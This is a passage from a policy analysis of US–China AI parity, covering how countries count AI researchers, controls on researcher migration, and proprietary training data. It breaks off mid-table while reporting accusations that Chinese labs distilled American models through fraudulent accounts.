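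The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework for comparing the United States with other countries. GAO asks analysts to choose an outcome first, such as influence over technical standards, and then pick indicators that bear on it, and so avoids settling on a definition. The indicators about people cover the workforce, education and mobility. Those for the workforce, taken from seven earlier indexes, include numbers of AI researchers and AI PhDs, but also healthy life expectancy and answers to AI questions on public websites. This flexibility suits a government reviewing its own policies, but two rivals using the framework would each choose the indicators that helped their case.

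### What each source of names leaves out

Conference papers are a popular source because they are public and name their authors. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used them for its Global AI Talent Tracker, for years the standard reference on the subject. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the first edition followed 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the field's leading conference. NeurIPS accepts about a fifth of submissions, so acceptance served as a test of quality. In *The Talent*, MacroPolo had criticised most earlier counts for ignoring differences in skill and covering only a single point in time.

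*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), by the University of Virginia institute NSDPI, defines researchers slightly more broadly, as anyone who has published in one of fifteen top venues for AI research. Until 2016, about 30% of these researchers had trained in the United States, but since 2020 the share has been below 20%. NSDPI concluded that the United States and its allies severely lag China.

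Paper-based counts miss many of the people who build frontier models, which is a serious weakness in a measure of AI parity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities produced one. But companies contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier. If a state's best researchers left its universities for a domestic laboratory that publishes nothing, a count of authors would show the state losing talent.

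Stanford HAI used a broader set of outputs for its own headcount. The data company Zeki looked for the people behind research, data repositories and new models, and found 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Switzerland had the most relative to population, at 110 per 100,000 people compared with 65 in the United States. The index states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data exclude China, so they can't support the one comparison that a US–China agreement would need.

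Interface's study has the same gap, since it covers only India and members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Online profiles are a doubtful source for China anyway. Brookings' *The people dilemma*, an earlier index that relied partly on LinkedIn, put China's current AI job market at the 48th percentile and India's at the 94th. A measure based on LinkedIn members probably reflects who uses LinkedIn more than who works on AI. Interface adds that strict privacy laws reduce the number of public profiles, which makes some countries' samples less representative.

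Degrees are easier to audit, but somebody has to decide which ones are relevant. American universities awarded 205 PhDs in "artificial intelligence" and 1,484 in "computer science" in 2022, according to the *AI Talent Report* by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Counting both groups makes the total eight times as large as counting only the first. The Council reviewed 2,320 fields of study and judged 154 relevant. China publishes only broad categories such as "science", so the Council compared the two countries on all science and engineering degrees, although about a third of the American graduates in that group studied something with little bearing on AI.

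On that broad measure, China awarded 99% more PhDs than the United States in 2022, but the Council also estimated that the United States produces 90% more of the top AI researchers with PhDs. Counting degrees also leaves out researchers who don't have one, such as those OpenAI has hired straight out of high school.

Payrolls would be the best source for an agreement about frontier AI, because they show who works for a developer now, whether or not those people publish. Companies keep them private, so none of these studies uses them, but a government could demand them or work from tax records. It would still have to separate researchers from other staff, since these records include both, as Whitfill and Wu's company figures did.

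### One researcher and three countries

Take a Chinese citizen who did a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California, and who now works in London for an American AI company. The answer to "whose researcher is this?" depends on the rule:

| Rule | Country that gets the researcher |
|---|---|
| Citizenship | China |
| Residence | United Kingdom |
| Employer | United States |
| Training, by highest degree | United States |
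| Training, by first degree | China |

If an agreement between the United States and China counted researchers by residence, a Chinese citizen working for a US employer but living in a third country would appear in neither total. If the United States counted by employer and China by citizenship, the same researcher would appear in both. If the agreement set an equal ceiling on the number of researchers, each government would have a reason to argue for whichever rule counted this researcher in the other country's total.

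Studies of where talent comes from often use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality, because most people start university in their home country. Interface notes that this works well for the United States, where 4% of undergraduates come from abroad. It works less well for the United Kingdom, where the share is 18%.

Which country leads in MacroPolo's data on top AI researchers depends on whether they are assigned by workplace or by undergraduate degree. In 2022, 42% of the top researchers in the sample worked in the United States and 28% in China, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. By undergraduate degree, almost half came from China and about 18% from the United States, according to OODA Loop, citing the New York Times. In a smaller group that MacroPolo called the most elite, the two countries were nearly level by origin, at 28% American and 26%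 Chinese, the MIT Technology Review (2024) reported.

Papers with many authors are also hard to count. The Economist's ranking of countries by top AI researchers, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), is based on where the first author of each NeurIPS paper works. This avoids counting a paper more than once, but it would count only one person for the DeepSeek-V3 report and leave out the other 198.

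Cases like the London researcher are common enough to matter. TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that Microsoft has 714 AI researchers in China, 29% of its worldwide total. Counting by residence assigns them to China, while counting by employer assigns them to the United States. Moving them hardly changes a national total in the tens of thousands, but they outnumber the 544 names on the DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 papers combined. The comparison is loose, since many of Microsoft's researchers probably don't work on frontier models, but it suggests that the choice between residence and employer matters more when "researcher" is defined narrowly.

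Residence is the better rule for inspections, because a government can question and regulate people on its own territory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes each state responsible for research within its jurisdiction. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, the treaty holds each of the three states responsible for its part. For measuring parity, counting researchers by employer is usually better, since the London researcher's ideas go into an American company's models. An agreement that used both rules would require two counts, which would have to be updated whenever researchers changed jobs or moved abroad.

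### Why published counts disagree about who leads

Two reports from July 2025 put different countries first. One came from Dongbi, a data company in Shenzhen, and an office of the UN Industrial Development Organization. Zhao (2025), in *报告解码近十年AI科研演进与产业脉动*, a Chinese news article on its release, says the report analysed 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. TMTPOST gives the report's headcounts as more than 63,000 researchers in the United States and either 52,000 or 53,000 in China, as its article includes both figures for China.

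Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) announced a study based on Dimensions, the company's research database. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*, the study found that China has 30,000 active AI researchers and the world's largest talent pool.

Digital Science found far fewer researchers in China than Dongbi did, even though it found about 60,000 AI publications for 2024 and Dongbi used only 14,786. Digital Science must therefore apply a stricter rule about who is active, or look at a shorter period. Dongbi's total appears to cover the whole decade, including people who published in 2016 and have since left the field. That would favour the United States, because China had fewer than 10,000 AI researchers at the start of the period. The time window probably explains much of the reversal. The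 choice of venues may explain some of the rest, since Dongbi used only leading journals and conferences, where American researchers are relatively stronger.

Dongbi's own data also reverse the order at the top. Of the 100 leading researchers, ranked by papers and citations, 50 work in China and 20 in the United States, according to Peng, in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field's global top*. To combine the two results, someone would have to decide how many ordinary researchers a top one is worth. Call that number w:

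United States: 62,980 + 20w

China: 52,950 + 50w

The totals are equal when w, the weight given to a top researcher, is about 334. The United States leads at lower weights and China at higher ones. Nobody has measured w, and two rivals would find it hard to agree on a guess.

Some lists of elite researchers favour the United States over China. Caixin Global's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.' Top AI Research Talent* (2023) reported that Tsinghua University's AI 2000 list for 2022 placed 1,146 leading researchers in the United States and 232 in China. It also reported that China had nearly a million people qualified to work in AI and related industries at the time. The World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017) cited totals of 78,000 AI experts in the United States and 39,200 in China.

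| What the count covers | United States | China | US total divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2017 | 78,000 | 39,200 | 2.0 |
| AI 2000 list, 2022 | 1,146 | 232 | 4.9 |
| MacroPolo's top researchers by workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 1.5 |
| MacroPolo's top researchers by first degree, 2022 | about 18% | almost half | about 0.4 |
| Dongbi's authors, 2015–2024 | 63,000 | 53,000 | 1.2 |
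| Dongbi's top 100, 2015–2024 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Named contributors to three models from each country | 2,164 | 544 | 4.0 |

The last row adds up the contributor lists for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 on one side and for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 on the other. It comes closest to counting the people who build frontier models, but each company decides whom to credit, and Google's list may include people based in Britain because it has a large AI laboratory in London.

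Any of these ratios could serve as the labour term L in the production formula from the previous section. With equal chips, equal weights and an elasticity of 1, research output rises with the square root of labour. The United States would then have between 0.6 and 2.2 times China's research output, depending on the row. The rows cover different years and groups, so the uncertainty about any one group is smaller than this range. A negotiator would still have to defend one row against a rival who preferred another.

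### A small elite or a broad base

People who think that a small elite decides the outcome can point to DeepSeek. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the roughly 200 researchers behind five of the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. The 200 researchers are less than half of one percent of Dongbi's figure for China. If a team this small can get close to the frontier, national totals hardly matter. A 2017 Tencent report had already distinguished a top tier of fewer than 1,000 people from the world's roughly 300,000 people with AI skills, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*.

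The evidence on where DeepSeek's team came from is good, but the evidence on why it succeeded is weaker. Zegart and Johnston studied one successful company, with no comparison group of equally qualified teams that failed, so they can't separate the effect of talent from that of chips, data or management. DeepSeek also built on methods published by thousands of other researchers who aren't listed among its authors. Contributor lists also don't show how many people a frontier model needs. Google credited nearly six times as many people for Gemini 1.5 as DeepSeek did for V3, which could reflect a difference in staffing or a more generous policy on credit.

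In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a technology with uses across the whole economy makes a country powerful when ordinary firms adopt it, which depends on a large supply of competent engineers. On this view, counting star researchers is the wrong way to measure a country's strength in AI. His main historical example is the late nineteenth century, when Germany had stronger scientific research, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread new manufacturing methods through more of its industries, and became the leading economic power.

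The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different outcomes. Ding is explaining economic power over several decades, while the DeepSeek case is about who can build a strong model within a year or two. For an agreement meant to stop either side racing ahead at the frontier, the relevant group is the few thousand people who work there. If the parties also care about military and industrial strength, equal numbers of frontier staff would not address most of their concerns, since one state might still have many times more engineers able to put the models to use. The elite view is more relevant to most current proposals, which aim at frontier development, but it makes counting harder because the people who matter most are a tiny part of any national total.

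### What a headcount would tell a treaty partner

A headcount can show change over time if the method stays the same. In MacroPolo's count, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. MacroPolo's choice of conference and its cutoff for top researchers are both open to dispute, but a shift that large under the same method is informative. Each side could use annual counts with a fixed method to see whether the other was building up its workforce, even if they never agreed on the levels.

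Declarations by frontier developers would be more useful than national totals. The world's top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a state to list its share by name. Inspectors could then interview a sample to see whether the people existed and did the work described, which they could not do with only a total. However, a rival could also use the list to choose whom to recruit or spy on.

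A ceiling on the number of AI researchers would be harder to enforce than a requirement to declare it, because employers would have a reason to lower their count by renaming jobs, using contractors and shortening author lists. Negotiators who tried to limit troops in Cold War Europe argued for years over how many soldiers there were, even though uniforms make soldiers easier to identify than researchers.

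Even an honest count would leave out how good the researchers are, how many chips each of them can use, and how much of the work AI systems now do. It would also do little to rule out a secret project. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed. A team the size of DeepSeek's would be easy to miss in the national figures, since the two numbers that TMTPOST gives for China, 52,000 and 53,000, differ by enough people to staff five such teams.

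## Migration, and how states control where researchers may go

Migration can upset parity between two states even if both obey limits on hardware. When a researcher moves abroad, one state loses a worker, the other may gain one, and know-how may cross the border. China and the United States both try to control this movement. China mainly restricts who may leave, while the United States restricts who may enter and what certain people may work on. Both governments can evidently identify the people they consider important, but neither tells the other who they are.

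### How one move changes the balance

Suppose states A and B have the same number of chips and 1,000 frontier researchers each. If 100 researchers move from B to A, A has 1,100 and B has 900, so the gap is twice the number who moved. If research output again rises with the square root of labour, A's output becomes

√(1,100 / 900) ≈ 1.11 times B's

If the same 100 people had gone to a third country, the ratio would be about 1.05.

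A single researcher's move can matter more than the change in headcount suggests if the researcher has valuable know-how. Suppose state B has a training method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, and state A doesn't know it. If one researcher moved from B to A and rebuilt the method there, B would lose that advantage, although the headcounts would barely change. B would normally still have the method, because the researcher's former colleagues know it.

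A treaty that sets the same limit on chips for both states could encourage migration. If state B has twice as many researchers as state A, each of B's researchers has half as much compute for experiments, which gives the more ambitious ones a reason to move to A.

### Where researchers have been moving

The newest migration data come from Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), which compares the public career profiles of about 1.6 million AI professionals in April 2024 and September 2025. For the first time in Interface's data, more of them moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. Between those dates, the share of AI professionals with a first degree from China fell from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, from 6.2% to 4.5% in France, and from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore. The Indian-trained share of the US AI workforce rose from 15.6% to 19.0%.

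Interface suggests that many of the Chinese-trained workers are going home, but its data cover China too poorly to show anyone arriving there. The fall also seems too large to come from departures alone, which would mean that about 30% of Chinese-trained AI workers left the United States in 17 months. Faster hiring of Indian-trained workers, fewer new arrivals from China and changes in who keeps a public profile probably account for part of it.

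A smaller study that followed named people found far fewer departures. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. This 87% stay rate is close to the long-term rate of around 90% for Chinese students who come to the United States for a PhD.

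With only 100 people, the margin of error runs from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed in the United States.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if established researchers are staying while fewer young ones arrive. In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-trained authors in MacroPolo's sample were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. In its 2022 study, MacroPolo noted that more were choosing to stay in China but didn't give a comparable figure.

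Stay rates also give every departure the same weight. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Two others took leadership roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

### China's published exit rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued new regulations on leaving and entering the country on 22 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September, according to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*. Lawyers know them as Order 841. Article 4, in the translation published as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials ban Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

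- *Border offences.* Immigration authorities may ban someone who has served administrative detention for document fraud or an illegal crossing, for six months to three years.
- *Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests.* A State Council department or a provincial government may impose a ban of the same length, starting from the person's return to China.
- *Breaches of export-control or technology-transfer rules that may endanger industrial or technological security.* The commerce ministry and other departments may impose a ban, and the article sets no maximum length.

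Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a case about AI technology could easily fall under that exception.

The technology clause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only to people who have broken a relevant rule. On their reading, officials may not use it against someone merely for being an AI engineer or working at a particular company. The order also does not create a general system of exit approvals.

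The scope of the clause therefore depends on China's other technology rules, which are expanding. Outbound investment regulations that took effect on 1 July ban companies from transferring restricted technology indirectly by posting technical staff abroad or training people there, according to investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the proposal would exempt foreign access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but not the transfer of the underlying technology or its installation on foreign servers. If the proposal becomes law, an engineer who helped a foreign company install a controlled model without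 permission could face an exit ban.

Song and Guan advise companies to check whether even conversations or remote access could count as a transfer, and to review engineers who plan to join a foreign competitor. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders won't know how broadly officials apply the rules until there are cases (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

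### Travel approvals reported by unnamed sources

The stricter controls are known only from press reports. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported, citing unnamed people, that some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but extending these restrictions to private firms was unusual. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not need permission.

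Bloomberg's sources say officials add people to the list based on how critical they are to the country, not only on their seniority or employer. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on it. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, said that officials had begun to extend the restrictions to families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article citing Bloomberg, says that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives need approval even for short trips, though this is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that Beijing plans to lengthen the list over time.

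These accounts share one origin, so their agreement doesn't corroborate them. The reported approvals also don't fit Article 4 as Song and Guan read it, since officials appear to choose people for their importance rather than for breaking a rule. The approvals began months before Order 841 took effect, so they may rest on the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which already allowed exit restrictions, or on informal pressure.

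### Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing went further in the case of Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as coding and market research. Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. In December Meta announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the investment in a one-line statement and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had complied with the law.

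O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) states that the purchase had closed in December and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by the time China moved to undo the deal. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities, while investigating, had also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

The one-line order gave no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, infers that regulators disregarded Manus's Singapore address because the founders, the engineers and much of the technology had come from China. He thinks the regulators were worried about losing skilled people as well as technology and data. Manus ran its agents on Western models instead of training its own, so any concern about its technology must have been about the engineering built around those models.

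By September, Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that officials had lifted the exit ban on the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and that the company had raised more than $500 million.

Beijing thus reversed the sale of Manus and kept its team out of an American company, but it could not take back anything Meta's engineers had learned in the months between the purchase and the order. If Manus's value lay mostly in its team, Beijing recovered most of it. Meta may still have any methods the team had already explained, and these could be where much of the value lay.

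### American controls on entry and work

The United States has no comparable exit list for AI researchers. Its measures affect who can enter the country, what foreigners may learn there, and what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers.

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Official guidance the following month exempted most extensions for people already in the country, although Interface writes that the fee also covers extensions. Interface counts the fee among the policies redirecting talent, but its data end in the month of the announcement, so the reversal in flows between the United States and Europe must have had other causes.

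The evidence on students is better. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46% in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26%, as visa waits lengthened and the government cut science funding. It doesn't separate the effects of the visa delays from those of the funding cuts. The declines matter for AI because non-residents earn 67% of the country's AI software-related master's degrees. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) argues that restricting educational exchange risks weakening the American talent base more than it harms China.

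American limits on entry affect parity in much the same way as Chinese limits on exit. A Tsinghua University graduate who can't get an American visa will often end up working in China, which is also the aim of Beijing's controls.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can join a project. The rule exempts US permanent residents, published information and basic research intended for publication. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that slow licensing was delaying the hiring of Chinese engineers at chip companies including Intel and Qualcomm. Those delays do not show how much technology the rule has protected. The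 rule was written with controlled hardware and software in mind, and many AI training methods are not on any control list.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so it applies to a Chinese-born engineer with an American passport who works in Shanghai. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled staff out of the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to work out whether they could stay.

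This is the clearest case of an American rule moving skilled people quickly. The rule's effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to isolate because the same package also restricted equipment sales. People could also avoid the rule by giving up American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

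### Whether restrictions keep researchers

China's travel approvals are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on retention, and the two predictions that follow are plausible but not backed by data. Bloomberg warned that the approvals might push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to list. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (quoted in Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

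By a rough calculation, even a small early-departure effect could cancel the benefit of the controls. Suppose 13 of 100 engineers would leave over six years without any controls, the rate at which the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left American institutions. If officials list the top ten and stop them all from leaving, they prevent 1.3 departures on average. An increase of only 1.5 percentage points in departures among the other 90 would cancel that gain. The controls might still be worthwhile if the ten matter far more than the rest, as someone who believes in the importance of small elites would expect.

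The best evidence that pressure drives researchers away comes from the United States. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to prosecutions of academics. Interface attributes a 75% increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent to the initiative. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed, and 42% of the university researchers who identified as Chinese in a 2021 survey felt that the government had racially profiled them. Most still stayed, which is consistent with the increase in departures because a 75% rise from a low rate, say from 2% a year to 3.5%, leaves the great majority in place.

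The China Initiative is an imperfect guide to what exit controls will do, because it made people uncomfortable but didn't stop them at the border. Exit controls can keep listed people in the country, but they can't make students abroad come home, and they give those students a reason to stay away.

Controls may also slow the spread of know-how without changing national totals much. Li, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects elite researchers to keep finding ways across borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If engineers from two states no longer mixed, each state would find it harder to copy the other's methods and would know less about how far ahead the other was.

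### What a treaty could take from these controls

China's reported list suggests that a state can identify its most important AI workers individually, which national headcounts can't do. American licensing similarly identifies individual foreign engineers who work with controlled technology, but a treaty partner would see very little of the list or the licensing.

| Control | Whom it covers | What the other state can see |
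|---|---|---|
| China's Order 841 | Citizens who break technology-export rules | The rule, but not every ban |
| China's reported travel approvals | People judged critical to the country, and some relatives | Press reports |
| US H-1B fee | New skilled workers from abroad | The rule and visa totals |
| US deemed-export rule | Foreign nationals who work with controlled technology | The rule, but not individual licences |
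| US-persons rule | Americans who support advanced Chinese chipmaking | The rule and some company withdrawals |

Each government also designed its controls to gain an advantage, so neither has a reason to restrain its own recruitment. Under a treaty, both states could instead report how many frontier staff arrive from the other each year and how many leave for it. China's figure for departures to the United States should roughly match the American figure for arrivals from China, so each side could partly check the other's report without exchanging names. The comparison would miss researchers who travel through a third country, and the totals would not show what any of the researchers knew.

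Asking states to stop their researchers from leaving would be much harder to defend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict that right for national security, but only by law and only as far as necessary. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, advised that states may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. Under that standard, it is hard to justify restricting people because officials have put them on a secret list of important people, and even harder to justify restricting their spouses and children.

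Order 841 is at least published, but its Article 4 lets officials impose a ban without going to court. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) singled out the power the order gives embassies and provincial governments to judge what a person did abroad. Chong warned that the range of people affected could be wide and potentially arbitrary. A treaty that obliged governments to retain their researchers would give officials another reason to impose such bans and make it harder for other countries to object.

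The US-persons rule is a less intrusive model, because it forbids particular work but leaves people free to travel and change jobs. It works as well as it does because an advanced chip factory is a large, known site where a company can tell which of its American employees are servicing machines. But an AI researcher can do forbidden work on a laptop connected to a data centre in another country.

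## Proprietary data: what it contributes and whether it can be declared

Data crosses borders more easily than researchers do, because copying a dataset leaves the original in place. States can still have very different data, because developers train partly on material they make, buy or collect in private, such as practice tasks written by experts and records of how people use their products. A state could declare roughly what kinds of data its developers use, and researchers are building tools that could let a rival check such a declaration for a known training run. A limit on data would be much harder to write, because two datasets of the same size can differ enormously in what a model learns from them.

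### Kinds of training data and who holds them

| Kind of data | Main use in training | Who holds it | How a rival could obtain or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | Pretraining | Anyone who collects it from the web | Easily, except from sites that block foreign visitors |
| Licensed works, such as books and news archives | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Publishers and the developers they license | Buy a licence, use substitutes or copy without permission |
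| User interactions | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Companies with popular AI products | Attract its own users or buy leaked transcripts |
| Expert-made tasks and practice environments | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developers and their suppliers | Pay its own experts, which is slow and expensive |
| Synthetic data, written by AI models | All stages | The developer that generated it | Generate its own or query the rival's model |
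| State-held records | Specialised models | Governments | Collect similar records at home |

Public text is the kind of training data least likely to give one rival an advantage. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, while Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3. Chinese firms have slightly better access, though. ARI points out that many Chinese websites block foreign IP addresses or require a phone number linked to a government ID, while Chinese firms can collect text from most American sites. This probably limits American models' knowledge of China more than their general capability.

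Copyright law affects the supply of licensed works. ARI counted at least 47 American copyright lawsuits over AI training data and about five in China, where the Communist Party's interests can override existing statutes. An American developer may therefore have to pay for books that a Chinese one uses with little legal risk.

User interactions are harder to replace, because a company needs users before it can learn from them. A coding assistant's records show which suggestions programmers accepted and where they had to step in. China has more than a billion internet users and the United States 316 million, but ARI notes that American platforms collect data from almost every country.

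Expert-made tasks have become more important as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning. Many of these tasks come as reinforcement learning environments, software for the model to practise in. An environment might contain a large program with a bug, plus hidden tests that show whether the model has fixed it. A rival with money and skilled people can build its own environments, but it needs time. Press reports in 2025 said that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Scher lists high-quality environments among the data that developers could lock down to slow the spread of AI capabilities.

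Synthetic data takes chips to produce, so a full count of chips already covers part of the resources required. But better models tend to write better synthetic data, which gives the leading developer an advantage that a chip count doesn't measure.

State-held records matter most for specialised models. ARI cites a national database of genetic and medical data that the Chinese government assembled to speed up biomedical research, and thinks developers are probably already training biology models on such databases. It also counts China's 700 million surveillance cameras as an advantage in pretraining data. That is less convincing for language models, since street video is much more useful for facial recognition than for teaching a model to write code.

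### Why counting tokens is misleading

Repeating data is one reason that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its value. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much a developer gains by going through the same text more than once. They fitted this formula:

D = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D is the amount of fresh data that would have been equally useful. The constant R*, which sets how fast repeats lose their value, came out at about 15.4. Four passes through one trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, forty passes are worth about 15 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 trillion. If one state has four trillion unique tokens and its rival has one trillion of similar quality, a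 count shows a fourfold gap, but the rival can nearly match one pass through the larger set by making four passes through its own.

Data quality matters even more. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens of carefully filtered web text. It scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's slightly larger Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but took about 15 trillion tokens and 6.6 times as much compute to train.

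The differences can be larger in fine-tuning. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues (2025) picked 817 difficult mathematics problems with clear, detailed solutions and fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. They compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on two much larger collections. AIME is a contest for strong high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

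| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between LIMO and OpenThoughts on that test could be partly luck. The 14-point gap on MATH500 is more convincing. Training on the 100,000 NuminaMath examples made the model worse.

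The same data can also be much more useful to one developer than to another. When Ye and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's older Qwen1.5 series on their 817 examples, it scored 9.2% on the AIME. The newer model had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, and the examples seem to have taught it to use that mathematics. So even a negotiator who could read a rival's whole dataset could not judge its value without knowing which model the rival planned to train on it.

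These experiments compare small models on a few tests, and nobody has published a similar comparison of frontier models. Their results do fit the rough breakdown of nanochat's low training cost, in which better data accounted for about a third of the gain.

### Training on a rival's model

Distillation lets one side use the other side's model as a source of training data. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most valuable answers include the reasoning that led to them, which is why leading developers hide or summarise that reasoning. The stronger model's owner keeps the same chips, people and datasets, so counting them would show no loss.

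Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

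In September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

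Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges and gives figures for five of the seven:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
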